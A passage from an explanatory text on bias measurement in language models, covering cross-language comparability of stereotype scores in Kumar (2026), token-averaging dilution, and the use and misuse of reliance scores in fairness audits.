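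They also re-examined eight attempts to remove bias from word embeddings. Each had reduced bias according to the measure it was designed to improve, but seven increased it according to theirs. The eight criteria don't include discriminant validity, however, so their tests don't show whether the measures also pick up something else. They recommend caution in using the measures to assess systems that make important decisions.

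### Comparing languages and tokenizers

Scores from two versions of a test are comparable only if both versions measure the same thing in the same way. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. A translated questionnaire can lack it if one question becomes harder in translation. A difference in average scores may then come from that question rather than from the people answering it.

In *Lost in Translation*, Kumar (2026) tested ten language models in eight languages. Each item offered a stereotyped and a non-stereotyped continuation of a text, and the score measured which one the model assigned the higher probability, with 0.5 meaning no preference. Every model scored highest in English, where the average was 0.536, compared with 0.506 in Hindi.

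Kumar reworded the English items to find out how much a score can change when the language stays the same. Rewording typically moved a model's average by 0.008. The drops for Hindi, Korean and Swahili were clearly larger than rewording could explain, which might suggest that the models are fairer in those languages.

The scores for individual items don't support that conclusion. An item's English score correlated at 0.48 with its score after rewording, but only at 0.23 with its score after translation. In Hindi, scores before and after rewording correlated at 0.84, so the Hindi scores were not just noisy. In most languages the models' preferences were also about as strong as in English, but they were on different items or in different directions, and partly cancelled out in the average. The models may hold different stereotypes in Hindi, or translation may have changed what the items express.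 Kumar's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, cause a further problem. Kumar's score averages over tokens:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*d* ÷ *n*))

where *d* is the total difference in log-probability between the two continuations and, to keep the example simple, both have *n* tokens. If *d* is 2, the score is 0.60 for a continuation of 5 tokens and 0.55 for one of 10. The model's preference is equally strong in both cases, but it looks weaker in the language that needs more tokens. Hindi scores seemed unusually close to neutral for this reason. When Kumar added up the log-probabilities instead of averaging them, the preferences were as strong as in English.

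The same dilution affects reliance scores that average importance over tokens, including scores for two English classifiers with different tokenizers. Word lists are also hard to translate, because languages mark gender in different places. Kumar had to discard 37 translated items whose two continuations had become identical, mostly because the pronoun no longer showed gender. An auditor who translated a list of English pronouns into Swahili could get a score near zero for a classifier that responds strongly to names or words like "mother".

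### Screening and false reassurance

Few reliance scores would pass all these tests, but an imperfect score can still save work. Suppose a swap would change 500 of a classifier's 10,000 decisions, and an auditor has time to check 1,000 by hand. A random selection would contain about 50 of the affected decisions. If the 1,000 decisions with the highest reliance scores contain 300, the auditor finds six times as many by using the score. Li and colleagues similarly want researchers to test imperfect measures in general rather than abandon them.

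The objection is that people rarely use a score only for screening. In the example, 200 affected decisions remain among the 9,000 that nobody checked, and a company could present those 9,000 as cleared. Wang and colleagues' failure to rank models by fairness suggests that a low average score also wouldn't justify choosing this classifier over another. Gan and colleagues state that their scores "are not fairness certifications", but a manager who sees only the number may not see that warning.

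A programming mistake can produce a reassuring result. When Kumar deliberately reintroduced two easily made errors in reading the benchmarks' labels, the models appeared to lean slightly against stereotypes in English, and none of the differences between languages remained reliable. An auditor would have seen no sign of the errors in the output.

The best protection is to check that the procedure can detect a known problem. Kumar added artificial shifts to the scores, and the test detected a shift of 0.06 in 94% of runs but a shift of 0.02 in only 19%. An auditor can similarly train a copy of the classifier on data in which "she" always leads to rejection. If the copy's reliance score is hardly higher than the original's, a low score for the original is not good evidence that it relies little on gendered words.
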